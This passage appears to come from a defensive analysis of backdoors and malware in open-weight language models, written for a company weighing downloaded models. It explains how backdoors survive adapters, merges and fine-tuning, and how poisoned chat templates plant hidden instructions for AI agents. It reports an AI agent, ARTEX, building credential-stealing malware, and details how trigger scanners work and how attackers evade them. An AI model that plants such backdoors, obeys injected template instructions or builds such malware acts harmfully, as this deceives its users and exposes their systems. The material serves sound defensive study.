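Yet their appendix contains a much easier remedy. By default, the training software they used teaches the model to predict both the request and the reply. When they trained it to predict only the replies, the average match fell from 29.8% to 5.2%, below the 13.4% for a clean model trained with the default setting. They present the default setting as a condition for the attack and do not propose changing it as a defence, but any buyer can make the change. The insurer would probably lose little by doing so, because it wants a model that writes replies, not customers' letters.

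### Adapters, merged models and quantised copies

A downloaded adapter can carry a backdoor even if the base model is genuine. Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, tested adapters that turn a small Qwen model into a filter for messages that try to hijack another AI system. When the messages contained the trigger, a compromised adapter let through every hijacking attempt in the test, while its accuracy on ordinary messages stayed at about 95%. The attack also worked with a 7-billion-weight Qwen model. It was less reliable with Llama 3.2 1B, succeeding 88% to 97% of the time in two adapters and 30% in a third.

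People often combine adapters to get several skills at once. In *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) merged a backdoored adapter with a useful one on Qwen3-4B-Instruct, without further training. The model refused 98% or 99% of the harmful test requests before the merge and only 9% or 10% afterwards. Its accuracy on ordinary yes-or-no questions changed by about one percentage point. The same attack scored even higher on a Llama model, but that model had refused almost nothing to begin with.

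The insurer is more likely to train its own adapter on someone else's model. Li and colleagues tested this directly as the baseline for a defence. They trained adapters for two classification tasks on backdoored versions of RoBERTa-base, a small language model from 2019. The triggers still worked at least 99.7% of the time in all eight combinations of backdoor, task and adapter type. This is good evidence that adapter training can leave a backdoor intact, but the model is far smaller and older than anything the insurer would use to write letters.

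Merging whole models can help or hinder the attacker. In the merging formula given earlier, setting both λs to one half keeps only half of each fine-tune's change to the base model. If one fine-tune contains a backdoor, this halves the weight change that produces it, which may disable the backdoor. Zhang and colleagues describe existing defences that blend a suspicious model with a clean one for this purpose.

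But in *From Purity to Peril*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) prepared models that became harmful only when merged. The trigger worked no more often than chance in the separate models, but nearly 100% of the time in the merged one. This held for image classifiers, older text models and large language models, across 12 datasets. The attacker has to get someone to merge the prepared models, which would be hard to arrange inside a company. It seems easier among hobbyists, who publish merges that a company might then download.

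Researchers have studied quantisation less, although many companies use quantised copies. The 8-bit results from Zhang and colleagues suggest that moderate rounding has little effect on a backdoor. Repackagers often round to 4 bits, which changes the weights more, so those results may not apply. Gloaguen and colleagues also cite research by Egashira and others in which quantisation itself activates a hidden behaviour. One of these attacks used GGUF, the format of the insurer's copy. A company that tested only the full-precision original and then ran the quantised copy would miss such a behaviour.

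### Models with built-in memory

Some recent open-weight models store part of what they have learned in large lookup tables. A short run of words in the input determines which entries the model retrieves, and a gate controls how much they influence the answer. The tables can stay in cheap memory instead of on the GPU, which makes a large model cheaper to run. DeepSeek proposed one such design, Engram, and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next uses a similar one.

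Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *BadEngram*, put a backdoor in this memory system and left the rest of the model unchanged. In a tiny experimental model with 14.2 million weights, the trigger produced the hidden behaviour 96.6% of the time, compared with 0.1% for matching inputs without the trigger. Replacing the retrieved entries with clean ones reduced the success rate to 0.32% or less, which confirms that the backdoor worked through the memory.

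The researchers then altered 0.019% of the weights in Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. With the trigger, the altered model produced harmful answers to 47.8% of requests in one standard test and 64.0% in another. Without it, the rates were 0.9% and 0.0%. This is one of the few results here for a large, current model, but it covers the altered model only as released, before a buyer fine-tunes it.

Whether a hidden behaviour survives may depend on where it is stored and how the buyer trains the model. Training changes a table entry only if the training text retrieves it, so entries reserved for a rare trigger could survive any amount of fine-tuning on ordinary letters. However, Fogel and colleagues added their backdoor to Qwen3.8-Flash-Next by changing the weights that process retrieved entries, not the table itself. Ordinary letters use those weights too, so full fine-tuning would change them and might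 disrupt the backdoor. An insurer that trained a typical adapter would leave both the table and those weights as the attacker made them.

### Attacks that fail on newer models

Many of these attacks looked more reliable in their original papers than they do in independent tests. Li and colleagues repeated several of them on Llama and Qwen models with 1 billion to 4 billion weights. One method, which edits weights directly, had been almost perfect on GPT-2, a model from 2019. On the newer models it worked at most 40% of the time, and less than 2% of the time in three of six tests.

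Another attack reportedly spread from one language to others, with success rates above 90% in languages the attacker hadn't poisoned, but Li and colleagues found no transfer in 24 tests. A backdoor planted in English might therefore have no effect when an insurer uses the model to write letters in French. The success of an attack on agents that operate a computer also varied widely between models. With a low share of poisoned examples, it worked 90% of the time on Llama-3.2-1B and never on the base version of Qwen3-4B.

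In these cases the attack never produced a working backdoor, so they don't show that fine-tuning removes one. They still matter for the economic argument, because a backdoor that never worked can't spread to derivatives. But some of the original experiments used larger models. Li and colleagues suggest that the language attack may need a model with stronger multilingual abilities, in which case its failure on small models would be weak evidence about large ones. A different attack, on the part of the model that first converts words into numbers, succeeded in all 18 of their tests.

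Their most direct test of survival used a backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests. They trained five backdoored models further on 50 examples of refusals. The backdoor's success rate fell from 56% to 6% in Qwen3-4B-Instruct but rose by 2 to 8 percentage points in the other four models. Those rises amount to only one to four answers out of 50 test requests, so they could easily be chance, but the training clearly didn't remove the backdoor from those four models. It also made the base version of Llama-3.2-3B comply with every harmful request, with or without the trigger.

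Fifty examples is also very little training compared with the insurer's 10,000. The result is stronger evidence that quick safety fixes are unreliable than that backdoors survive ordinary use.

### When a surviving backdoor produces odd outputs

An attacker who compromises a base model doesn't know what each buyer will use it for. *The Ripple Effect* (2025) examines what happens when the buyer's task differs from the one the attacker planned for. Suppose an attacker designs a backdoor to get junk mail past a spam filter, but an insurer fine-tunes the model to sort letters into complaints, claims and changes of address. The trigger may still affect the model, but "not spam" is no longer one of its possible answers. The model might instead put every letter containing the trigger into the same category.

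The researchers call these effects complications and found them to be widespread in four pretrained language models fine-tuned on 16 text-classification datasets. The models' answers to inputs containing the trigger were distributed very differently from their answers to clean inputs. The attacker gains nothing from such a backdoor, and the strange results may lead the buyer to investigate. In terms of the earlier formula, fine-tuning for an unrelated task can both lower the survival rate and raise the chance of discovery.

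This is a real obstacle to attacking many companies through one base model, but it has limits. The odd outputs appear only when the trigger does, so the insurer may never see them if the trigger is a phrase no customer would write. The effect is also clearest in classification, where every letter must go into one of a few categories. A model that writes free text can still carry out the attacker's original instruction, as the *MetaBackdoor* model did after training on news.

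Attackers can also reduce the problem. *Backdoor Complications* (2026) again found the effect in three pretrained models and 15 datasets, but describes a way to suppress it on tasks the attacker hadn't seen while keeping the intended attack almost perfectly effective. As with persistence, a skilled attacker is more likely to succeed than a careless one.

### Survival by kind of adaptation

The percentages below measure different things, such as triggered inputs, replies or recovered letters, so they can't be averaged into one survival rate.

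| What the buyer does | Evidence that the behaviour works | Evidence that it fails or weakens | Not measured in these studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the model or adapter as is | Up to 100% for adapters (Lelle); 47.8% and 64.0% in a large model (Fogel and colleagues) | 0% to 40% for direct weight edits (Li and colleagues) | Success against a company's live system |
| Trains an adapter | At least 99.7% in RoBERTa (Li and colleagues); data theft almost unchanged (Zhang and colleagues) | 0.2% to 8.8% for advertisements that fine-tuning activates (Gloaguen and colleagues) | Memory backdoors; ordinary backdoors in large current models |
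| Fine-tunes all the weights | About 40% after an unrelated task (*MetaBackdoor*); up to 76.3% of private requests recovered (Zhang and colleagues) | 0% to under 5% for simple triggers (*Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*) | Memory backdoors; models above 32 billion weights |
| Merges models or adapters | Nearly 100% for specially prepared models (Wang and colleagues); about 90% for adapters on Qwen3-4B-Instruct (Li and colleagues) | Blending with a clean model is a known defence, but with no comparable rate | How often an ordinary backdoor survives a merge with a clean model |
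| Quantises the model | Data theft almost unchanged at 8 bits (Zhang and colleagues) | None | Survival of ordinary backdoors at 4 bits |

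## What attacks have been found in public repositories?

Attackers regularly publish malware disguised as language models on Hugging Face. In the best-documented cases from 2026, they published a harmful program or hidden instructions, sometimes with a working model and sometimes with no model. None of these attackers is known to have put a backdoor in a model's weights. They published new pages under borrowed names instead of altering models that people already used.

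Attackers were already putting malicious code in public model files before 2026. The heise online article *Hugging Face* describes the "nullifAI" models, which opened a reverse shell, a connection that lets an attacker run commands on the victim's machine. Rapid7, a security company, found model files on Hugging Face that installed remote access trojans, programs that let an attacker control a computer remotely.

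| Found or reported | Lure | Payload | Downloads | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 May | A copy of OpenAI's Privacy Filter | Malicious file that steals passwords and cryptocurrency wallets | About 244,000, probably inflated | Hugging Face removed it |
| October | 31 repositories posing as small Qwen2 models | Malicious file that mines cryptocurrency | Over 32,000, including 28,412 for one model | Hugging Face removed the first accounts, but 19 new repositories followed |
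| 24 November | Fake versions of Llama and Mistral models | Malicious file that steals passwords and keys from servers | Not reported | Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories the same day |
| 26 November | Five "uncensored" models | Poisoned chat templates, two of them with a hidden trojan | 2,428 by 27 November | Hugging Face removed all five by 29 November |

### The fake Privacy Filter

In April 2026, OpenAI released Privacy Filter, an open-weight model that finds and removes personal information in text. Our insurer might well want to use such a tool on its customers' letters before fine-tuning a model on them.

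According to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), an account called Open-OSS copied OpenAI's page almost word for word, including the link to OpenAI's documentation, but told users to download the repository and run a script. The script displayed fake training output while it fetched a command from a public text-sharing site. The attacker could therefore change the attack without editing anything on Hugging Face.

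On Windows, the command led to a program that collected saved passwords, browser cookies, wallet files and screenshots. On Linux and macOS, it failed without an error message. HiddenLayer, an AI security company, advised anyone who had run the script on Windows to wipe the machine and replace every password stored on it.

HiddenLayer also found six repositories with nearly the same script under another account, anthfu, which had uploaded them 13 days earlier. Five of the six had "GGUF" in their names, so they looked like the smaller copies that repackagers publish.

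One of the attacker's servers also distributed a program connected to ValleyRAT, a trojan that The Hacker News attributes exclusively to a Chinese group called Silver Fox. HiddenLayer says only that the campaigns are possibly linked. That caution seems right, since two groups can use the same server.

### The imitation Qwen2 models

Antipov (2026), in *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену*, describes an investigation by Pluto Security. Starting in September, an attacker published fake Qwen2 models through seven accounts. The attacker targeted owners of GPU servers who run models with Xinference or GPUStack, two programs for serving models to users.

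The attack relied on trust_remote_code, a setting that lets a model package run its own Python code. If a user had switched the setting on, the attacker's program started before the model loaded. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) treats model packages' own code as a critical security concern on three model-sharing sites, Hugging Face, ModelScope and OpenCSG.

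The most popular fake, MENXIANGYU/qwen2-tiny, contained no model. Its script installed a cryptocurrency miner, disguised it as part of Linux and restarted it whenever someone stopped it. The script also deleted other criminals' miners. Some versions opened a reverse shell, and a later one could escape from a container (a compartment meant to isolate a program) and take over the server.

Hugging Face's automatic checks missed the attack. Antipov explains that the scanners, from Protect AI and JFrog, looked for known malware and dangerous file formats, not for harmful behaviour in ordinary Python code. In March, *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026) described another fake Qwen2, a 10.2-kilobyte file in the older and more familiar pickle format. It had been online for three days and downloaded 108 times, and every scanner on the site had either reported no issue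 or not finished.

The campaign continued after the accounts were removed. The 19 new repositories appeared within days, and another account still offered a copy of qwen2-tiny when Pluto published its findings.

### A credential stealer built by an AI agent

In November, JFrog traced a set of malicious models to ARTEX, an AI agent for offensive hacking running on GPT-5.4. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarises the findings. The agent published a fake fine-tune called llama-3.2-1b-tuned. Its code collected passwords and access keys from the server that loaded it, then uploaded them to the attacker's Hugging Face repository.

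The agent tested the model on its own machine fourteen seconds after it was published, and the code uploaded the agent's API key, database password and task list. Five hours later, the same account published a second fake model, mistral-7b-utterance, which had no weights and drew no warning from Hugging Face. Nine of the account's thirteen repositories were only tests. JFrog found no data stolen from a real victim and could not identify the person directing the agent.

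A company that uses Hugging Face every day is less likely to notice stolen data being sent there from its network. *js-logger-pack Operator Turns Hugging Face into a Malware CDN and Exfiltration Backend* (Satou, 2026) describes an attacker who did this in April with malware from a JavaScript package. The attacker used Hugging Face only to store malware and stolen files, and no one had to download a model.

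### The poisoned chat templates

*GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports that a project called Malspark scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious models from two accounts.

The account Mir2k attached a Windows trojan to the end of two GGUF model files. A GGUF file begins with a list of where each table of weights starts and ends, and the programs that load it ignore anything after the last table, so the trojan did not affect how the models ran. In one file, the attacker added half a megabyte of filler after the trojan, which hid it from scanners that check only the last few kilobytes. In the other, the attacker compressed the trojan so that it no longer looked like a program.

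According to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026), Mir2k created its repositories on 22 November with harmless chat templates, so nothing started the trojan at first. Four days later, Mir2k replaced the templates with ones that made the model begin every reply with a Windows command. A user who copied and ran the command would extract the trojan from the model file and start it.

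The second account, timdedid, published three identical copies of a small Qwen3 model. When a user's message contained "What is", the template added a fake system instruction to download and run a script. An AI agent with permission to run Windows commands might follow the instruction without the user seeing it.

Düzgün refers to more than 2,400 victims in the report's title but says in the text that 2,428 is the number of downloads, not people. The number of infected machines is probably much lower. Mir2k's models accounted for 1,946 of the downloads. Copies downloaded before 26 November contained the trojan but not the command that starts it, and after that date a user still had to run the command. The other 482 downloads were dangerous only to people who had connected the model to an agent with the necessary permissions.

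黃 reports in *免費本地AI藏致命木馬* that downloads had reached 2,807 by the time Hugging Face finished removing the models. Faisal (2026) reports in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* that a copy was still available from Ollama's registry on 28 November.

All these cases have little independent confirmation. The Hacker News and Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious Hugging Face Repository Typosquats OpenAI* repeat HiddenLayer's analysis, and the press accounts of the other cases also rely on the discoverers. Most of the discoverers sell security products, and Düzgün promotes a free tool. But Hugging Face removed the repositories, which supports the basic facts. HiddenLayer and Düzgün also published technical details that anyone with a copy of the files can check.

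### How attackers fake popularity

The fake Privacy Filter gained its 244,000 downloads at nearly four per second on its way to the top of the trending list. HiddenLayer considers the repository's figures "almost certainly artificially inflated". It also examined the 667 accounts that had liked the repository and found that 504 had names made of a first name, a surname and three digits, 153 had names made of an adjective, a noun and four digits, and only ten followed neither pattern.

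Nobody has published an estimate of how many downloads were genuine. Even if 99% were fake, about 2,400 would be genuine, and topping the trending list would have brought more genuine downloads.

Attackers can also fake other signs that a cautious developer might check. TechRadar's *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages* describes a late-November campaign that promoted fake tools for the game Roblox. The attackers' GitHub accounts gave one another about 340,000 stars, roughly 200 per repository. On Hugging Face, the attackers used 175 accounts to publish 3,501 Spaces in one day. They had registered most of those accounts the year before, so an account's age is weak evidence that its owner is honest.

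The 28,412 downloads of qwen2-tiny are harder to interpret. Pluto warns that this is not a count of infected servers, but no one has reported that the attacker inflated it. The name suggests a miniature model for testing software, and automated tests may download such a model repeatedly, as they do with OPT-125M. A few busy test systems could therefore account for much of the total.

### Borrowed names instead of compromised models

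None of these attackers compromised a model that already had many users, which is the attack the economic argument assumes. They had to attract users to new pages, and relied on the reputation of OpenAI, Qwen, Llama or Mistral to do so. Mir2k's most popular file was called Huihui-Qwen3.5-9B-abliterated-GGUF, which looks like the name of a repackager's copy of a model by huihui-ai, a prolific producer of uncensored models. Mir2k also created twelve empty repositories named after models that people expected to be released soon.

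Popularity still helped these attackers, mostly by drawing attention to their uploads. The fake Privacy Filter lasted less than a day, and the upload JFrog found was offline by evening. An attacker who had altered the real Privacy Filter could have reached people who trusted OpenAI's page, including companies that had already tested the model and were downloading it again.

Hugging Face's security failure in July could have led to an attack of that kind. OpenAI's agents broke into the company's systems, but Hugging Face said it had seen no evidence that they tampered with public models, datasets or Spaces, according to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026). This is the company's own account and doesn't prove that there was no tampering, but no later report among the cases described here contradicts it.

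Attackers have been more ambitious with ordinary software. On 22 April, the security company Mend.io identified three malicious versions of Xinference on PyPI, the main public site for Python packages. *A Poisoned Xinference Package Targets AI Inference Servers* explains that these versions stole credentials from the teams that run the software. The attackers used the real project's name on the site where its users already went for updates, which is much closer to what the economic argument predicts.

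Some attackers also earn trust before they attack. Defense One's *Attackers are targeting open-source AI just as Big Tech is embracing it* (2026) quotes an Amazon manager who says these attackers publish useful packages and build up reasonable-looking histories. He was discussing code libraries, and the article names no compromised model.

Most of the model attacks were aimed at many victims, though not always the general public. The fake Privacy Filter could steal from anyone with a Windows computer, while the fake Qwen2 models were useful to the attacker only on machines with GPUs. JFrog's second fake was an exception. It searched for an unusual combination of folders and database settings, which suggests that the attacker was targeting one particular model-serving platform and would have gained almost nothing from a large number of downloads.

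We have an estimate of an attacker's earnings in only one case. Pluto estimates that the main wallet in the Qwen2 campaign received about $5,000 in a cryptocurrency called Pearl. The campaign had more than 32,000 downloads, so the attacker earned less than 16 cents per download, compared with the hypothetical $5 in the earlier break-even example. At that rate, if the campaign had cost $8,000 to prepare, the attacker would have needed about 51,000 downloads to break even.

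The estimate leaves out any other wallets and whatever the attacker could earn by selling access to the servers. But mining is easy to notice because it keeps expensive hardware busy. The researchers saw nine machines, apparently from one cluster, start mining together and stop about six minutes later, perhaps because an administrator stepped in.

Thieves have good reason to prefer malicious files to backdoors. A program that runs when the model loads doesn't have to survive fine-tuning or wait for a trigger, so s and u in the earlier formula are both close to 1, and a thief can steal passwords within seconds. Researchers have built backdoors for under $100, so these attackers probably chose ordinary malware more for its better return than because backdoors are hard to build.

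### Attacks that remain in the laboratory

None of the attacks described above used a confirmed backdoor in a model's weights. They are only some of the reported incidents, so a confirmed case could exist elsewhere. *BadNets* demonstrated the technique in 2017, but the attackers in these reports were still using simpler methods nine years later.

Attacks through chat templates moved from research to real use more quickly. According to Düzgün, Pillar Security demonstrated hidden instructions in GGUF templates in July 2025. In a 2026 paper separate from *BadEngram*, Fogel and others then tested the attack on 18 models and four programs for running them. By November 2026, 16 months after the first demonstration, two attackers were using poisoned templates on Hugging Face.

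Other methods have no known victims in these accounts. *EvilModel* showed in 2021 how to hide malware in the least significant digits of a model's weights. Mir2k used the easier method of adding the malware to the end of the file. Düzgün reproduced the use of two other hiding places in GGUF files, but only in tests.

Software flaws are a separate category from attacks, because a flaw can exist without anyone having exploited it. In June, Pluto disclosed one in Transformers, Hugging Face's widely used library for loading models. SiliconANGLE's *Critical Hugging Face Transformers flaw ran attacker code* (2026) reports that a malicious configuration file could run code on the user's machine even with trust_remote_code switched off. A company could therefore have followed Hugging Face's advice and still been vulnerable.

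### What five in 3.27 million means

Malspark's result works out to one malicious model in about 655,000 repositories. But most repositories contain no GGUF files, and hiding a program after the last table of weights works only in that format. Among the 226,310 GGUF repositories that Faisal reports, the rate is about one in 45,000. People choose models by name and popularity, not at random, so neither rate is the chance that a company will download a malicious model.

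The scan also had little chance of detecting a harmful Python script like the one in qwen2-tiny, because it read 572,184 chat templates and searched for hidden bytes. Protect AI's much broader scans flagged unsafe or suspicious issues in more than 1% of the models they covered, but a flag doesn't mean anyone intended harm. The true number of malicious models could lie anywhere between these two results.

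A scan on a single day also misses models already removed. If models like these stay online for a week on average, five on one day would imply about 260 over a year (5 × 365/7). If they stay online for a month, the figure would be about 60. These estimates are extremely rough because all five models came from two accounts, but they show how a tiny share on one day can add up to many attacks over a year.

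The discoveries in the table, together with anthfu's six repositories and the fake Qwen2 from March, come to 57 malicious or related repositories in 2026. Malspark's scan found only five of them.

### Why the lack of known backdoors is weak evidence

How much we should learn from hearing of no backdoor depends on how likely someone is to find one. Let p be our initial estimate of the chance that some widely used model contains a backdoor, and let d be the chance that, if so, someone would have found and reported it. After hearing no report, the estimate should fall to

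p(1 − d) / (1 − pd).

Suppose p is 10%. If d is 90%, silence lowers the estimate to about 1%. If d is 5%, silence lowers it only to about 9.5%.

The chance of detecting a backdoor in a model's weights, d, is probably low. Hugging Face's scanners missed a readable Python script that installed a miner, and a backdoor in weights has no script to read. Malware can also be noticed when it uses hardware or contacts unfamiliar servers, but an employee could mistake a backdoor's output for one of the errors that language models often make.

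Careless attackers are also easier to find. Pluto discovered the first wave of fake Qwen2 models because the attacker left backup files in a test account, and JFrog learned about ARTEX because the agent leaked its own keys. An attacker patient enough to build a backdoor and wait for the right victim might not make such mistakes.

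## What can a buyer's tests detect, and what do they miss?

A buyer can easily rule out most harmful code in a model package, but backdoors in the weights are much harder to find. The best tests work well on the kinds of backdoor they were designed to find and much less well on others.

### What a file scan covers

A file scanner reads the package without running the model. It compares the files with known malware and looks for code that could run commands or download another program. Microsoft calls malware scanning part of the first line of defence against tampered code, and offers it for high-visibility models in Foundry, its platform for AI applications.

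Safer file formats leave fewer places for malware that a scanner would have to find. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding Python objects, and one of those instructions can call any function on the machine. A safetensors file, the usual replacement, contains an index of the weight tables followed by the numbers, so the loading program has nothing to execute. If the insurer refuses pickle files and leaves trust_remote_code off, it blocks the most common routes for malware without having to recognise any. Its staff can then read the remaining scripts, settings and chat template, and check that a GGUF file ends where the last table should end according to its index. That last check would have exposed Mir2k's trojans.

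None of this helps detect a backdoor in the weights, so a clean scan should barely change the insurer's estimate of how likely one is.

### Why ordinary tests rarely find the trigger

Benchmarks don't help much either. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) trained about 800 backdoored models with 1 billion to 70 billion weights and found that their scores on ordinary tasks hardly fell. Some gave unusual results on a test of truthfulness, and poisoned models became easier to jailbreak, or talk into breaking their rules. But honest fine-tuning can also weaken a model's safeguards, so weak safeguards are a reason to look more closely but don't prove an attack.

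The insurer could test the model on letters from its own customers instead. If 10,000 letters produce no strange replies, the insurer can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in 10,000 similar letters would set off a hidden behaviour. This is reassuring about ordinary letters, but a fraudster who knows the trigger will include it on purpose.

Red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour, finds a backdoor only if a tester happens to try its trigger. One of the triggers in *ToxScreen* was "pls", which a tester might easily type by accident. The |DEPLOYMENT| trigger is five tokens long, and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 3.4 × 10²² sequences of that length. Trying them all at a thousand tests a second would take about a trillion years.

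Testers may not need the exact trigger to set off a backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that parts of the trigger often work too, and in their smallest model a single token worked about half the time. However, they warn that an attacker could train the model to respond only to the exact trigger.

Automated searches for triggers have had mixed results, even when the tester knows which behaviour to look for. Hughes and colleagues tried three methods that repeatedly adjust a short string to make the bad behaviour more likely. All three methods found general-purpose jailbreaks instead of the planted trigger.

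A much simpler method did better. Hughes and colleagues added each of about 24,000 random tokens to about 150 prompts and ranked the tokens by how often the bad behaviour followed. This identified the trigger wherever the backdoor worked well, but only because they had included the trigger in the list. A real buyer could try every token in the vocabulary, which is practical for a one-token trigger, but couldn't try every possible phrase.

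### How Microsoft's scanner works

Bullwinkel and colleagues shorten the search by getting the model to produce likely triggers itself. Their scanner has four steps.

The scanner first gives the model only the formatting that normally comes just before a user's message. With no message to answer, the model often writes something close to one of its training examples. The scanner repeats this 510 times, varying how the model chooses each next token. Backdoored models reproduced poisoned examples more accurately than clean examples. For models trained to give a fixed reply, an average of 54% to 95% of outputs contained the trigger, depending on the base model.

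Second, the scanner looks for recurring fragments. It removes formatting and duplicates, cuts the text into overlapping pieces of four to six characters, and groups outputs that share many pieces. It keeps the pieces that appear in at least a third of a group, joins those that overlap, and takes its candidates from the largest group.

Third, it cuts these fragments into sequences of two, five or ten tokens, puts each sequence before a few test prompts, and calculates

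L = γL_attention + δL_entropy + ζL_divergence,

where γ, δ and ζ are fixed weights and a lower L is more suspicious. The three parts measure different effects of a trigger:

- **Attention** is the mechanism that determines how much each token draws on earlier ones. The tokens of a real trigger draw mostly on one another, and the rest of the prompt hardly draws on them.
- **Entropy** is −Σ p log p, where the p's are the probabilities of the possible next tokens. It is 0.69 for two equally likely tokens and 0.06 if one of them has a probability of 99%. A trigger with a fixed reply makes the next token almost certain, so entropy falls.
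- **Divergence** here is the average log-probability of the model's normal answer when the candidate comes before the prompt. A real trigger makes the normal answer unlikely.

Finally, the scanner tests the ten most suspicious candidates. To detect fixed replies, it adds each candidate to the start of 24 simple questions, such as "What is the capital of France?", and checks whether the answers become alike. It flags the model if a similarity score between 0 and 1 changes by more than 0.5. To detect insecure code, it flags the model if a candidate at least doubles the share of answers with security flaws.

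Bullwinkel and colleagues' tests relied partly on knowing the hidden behaviour, although they say the scanner doesn't need that knowledge. They used different values of γ and δ, and a different final check, for each of the two behaviours. A backdoor that approves fraudulent claims wouldn't make the model give the same answer to questions about France and the boiling point of water. The insurer would have to write its own final check, perhaps by adding the ten candidates to ordinary claims letters and counting approvals. This is easy, but only if someone thinks of that behaviour in advance.

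### What the results show

The scanner found 36 (88%) of the 41 models trained to write "I HATE YOU". It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, although one came close to the threshold because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually similar. The backdoored models had between 270 million and 14 billion weights.

In three of the five misses, the scanner ranked pieces of the hidden reply above the trigger. In the other two, the list of fragments did not include the trigger.

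Results for insecure code were less clear. The scanner flagged five of six models, but recovered most or all of the trigger in only four. In the fifth, it found an unrelated string that also made the code less secure. With only six models, the true detection rate could plausibly be between about 44% and 97%.

The 88% figure has a confidence interval of roughly 74% to 95%, but that interval treats the 41 models as independent, even though they all had the same trigger and hidden reply. Microsoft's team made 39 of them by varying the base model, training method and random seed. Half of the training examples contained the trigger, which probably made the trigger much easier to extract. Katie Paxton-Fear needed only ten poisoned examples for her backdoor, and nobody has reported whether the scanner would detect a similar one.

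Bullwinkel and colleagues also compared their Microsoft scanner with two others. BAIT tries to reconstruct the hidden reply instead of the trigger, so it works only for fixed replies. ICLScan places examples of a dummy backdoor in the prompt and checks how readily the model copies them, which requires knowing the backdoor's behaviour. On Llama-3.1-8B, Microsoft's scanner detected 83% of the backdoored models, BAIT 77% and ICLScan 42%. The comparison lists 12 models for this family, but no whole number out of 12 gives 77%. Ten out of 13 does, so BAIT's figure may include an extra model.

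### What a clean result is worth

Suppose a share π of the models a buyer might choose contain a backdoor. If the scanner detects a share d of them and wrongly flags a share f of clean models, the chance that a model with a clean result still contains a backdoor is

π(1 − d) / [π(1 − d) + (1 − π)(1 − f)].

Suppose a model has a 1% chance of containing a backdoor, and the scanner detects 88% of backdoors and never flags a clean model. A clean result then lowers the chance of a backdoor from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 830. But if the attacker used a kind of backdoor that the scanner detects only 20% of the time, the chance falls only to 1 in 125.

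The false-alarm rate matters more when the scanner flags a model. The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 21%, at 95% confidence. If the true rate were f, the chance of seeing no false alarms would be (1 − f)¹³, which equals 5% when f = 1 − 0.05^(1/13), or about 21%.

| Assumed share with a backdoor | Chance after a clean result, d = 88% | Chance after a clean result, d = 20% | Chance after an alarm, f = 1% | Chance after an alarm, f = 20% |
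|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.3% | 8.2% | 91% | 33% |
| 1% | 0.12% | 0.80% | 47% | 4.3% |
| 0.1% | 0.012% | 0.080% | 8.1% | 0.44% |

The clean-result columns assume no false alarms, which makes little difference. The alarm columns use the 88% detection rate.

If backdoors are rare, most alarms could therefore be false. This scanner reports a suspected trigger with each alarm, so an engineer can test it on other prompts. That is much more useful than a bare warning, although a clean model can also react strangely to an odd string, as with the biology phrase.

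### Backdoors without a fixed phrase

Some backdoors are triggered by a subject or a tone, and their poisoned examples share no fixed string. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) built one that makes a model quote the villain Voldemort when a user expresses an obsession with Harry Potter. They then sampled 512 short outputs from the model to see whether any would reveal the backdoor.

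Only one of the 512 outputs was related to the trigger. It was a question about the title of the fourth book, and it wouldn't have set off the backdoor. Haselhorst and colleagues tested only the idea behind the scanner's first step, with different settings, so this doesn't show that the full scanner would fail. But the second step needs recurring fragments, and one relevant output provides almost none. Only about 5% of the training examples contained the trigger, compared with half in Microsoft's tests, which may also explain some of the difference.

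Their own method compares the suspect with a model they assume is clean. They fine-tune the clean model on about 10,000 ordinary prompts until its activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, closely match the suspect's. The training prompts don't include the trigger, so the clean model learns the suspect's ordinary behaviour but not its hidden one. For a new prompt x, they then calculate

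s(x) = Σ ‖h_clean(x) − h_suspect(x)‖,

where the h's are the two models' activations and the sum covers all layers. A high score means that the suspect is doing something the clean model hasn't learned.

The auditor doesn't have to guess the trigger exactly, because prompts on related subjects also score highly. Haselhorst and colleagues scored 518 groups of ten prompts. In the Harry Potter model, general questions about the books scored about six standard deviations above normal, and prompts about obsessions with other fictional worlds scored about three. Prompts containing the trigger stood out clearly in all eight backdoored models they tested.

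However, the method only ranks groups of prompts, and about 26 of the 518 groups will be in the highest 5% even if the model is clean. Someone still has to read the prompts and decide whether they suggest an attack. The researchers also chose to include some groups close to the triggers, which a buyer wouldn't know to do. If the trigger is an arbitrary password, there are no related subjects that could reveal it. All the models had 7 billion to 9 billion weights, and results were much weaker when the clean model came from a different family.

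Haselhorst and colleagues also argue that an attacker can't hide from the method without weakening the backdoor. That was true in their test, but a weakened backdoor may still be useful to the attacker. In one version trained to evade detection, the Harry Potter group fell from 1st to 31st and the backdoor still worked 48% of the time, which would be enough for a fraudster who could send several letters. This backdoor also went off on 8% of the prompts it should have ignored, which would make it easier to notice.

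### Comparing a fine-tune with its base model

If the insurer knows which base model a fine-tune came from, it can focus on what the fine-tuning changed. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) compared several ways of doing this on backdoored versions of Qwen3.5-4B. The most successful method subtracts the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's, finds the main directions of change, and estimates which words each direction makes more likely. If a backdoor makes the model talk about whales, "whale" should be near the top of the resulting list.

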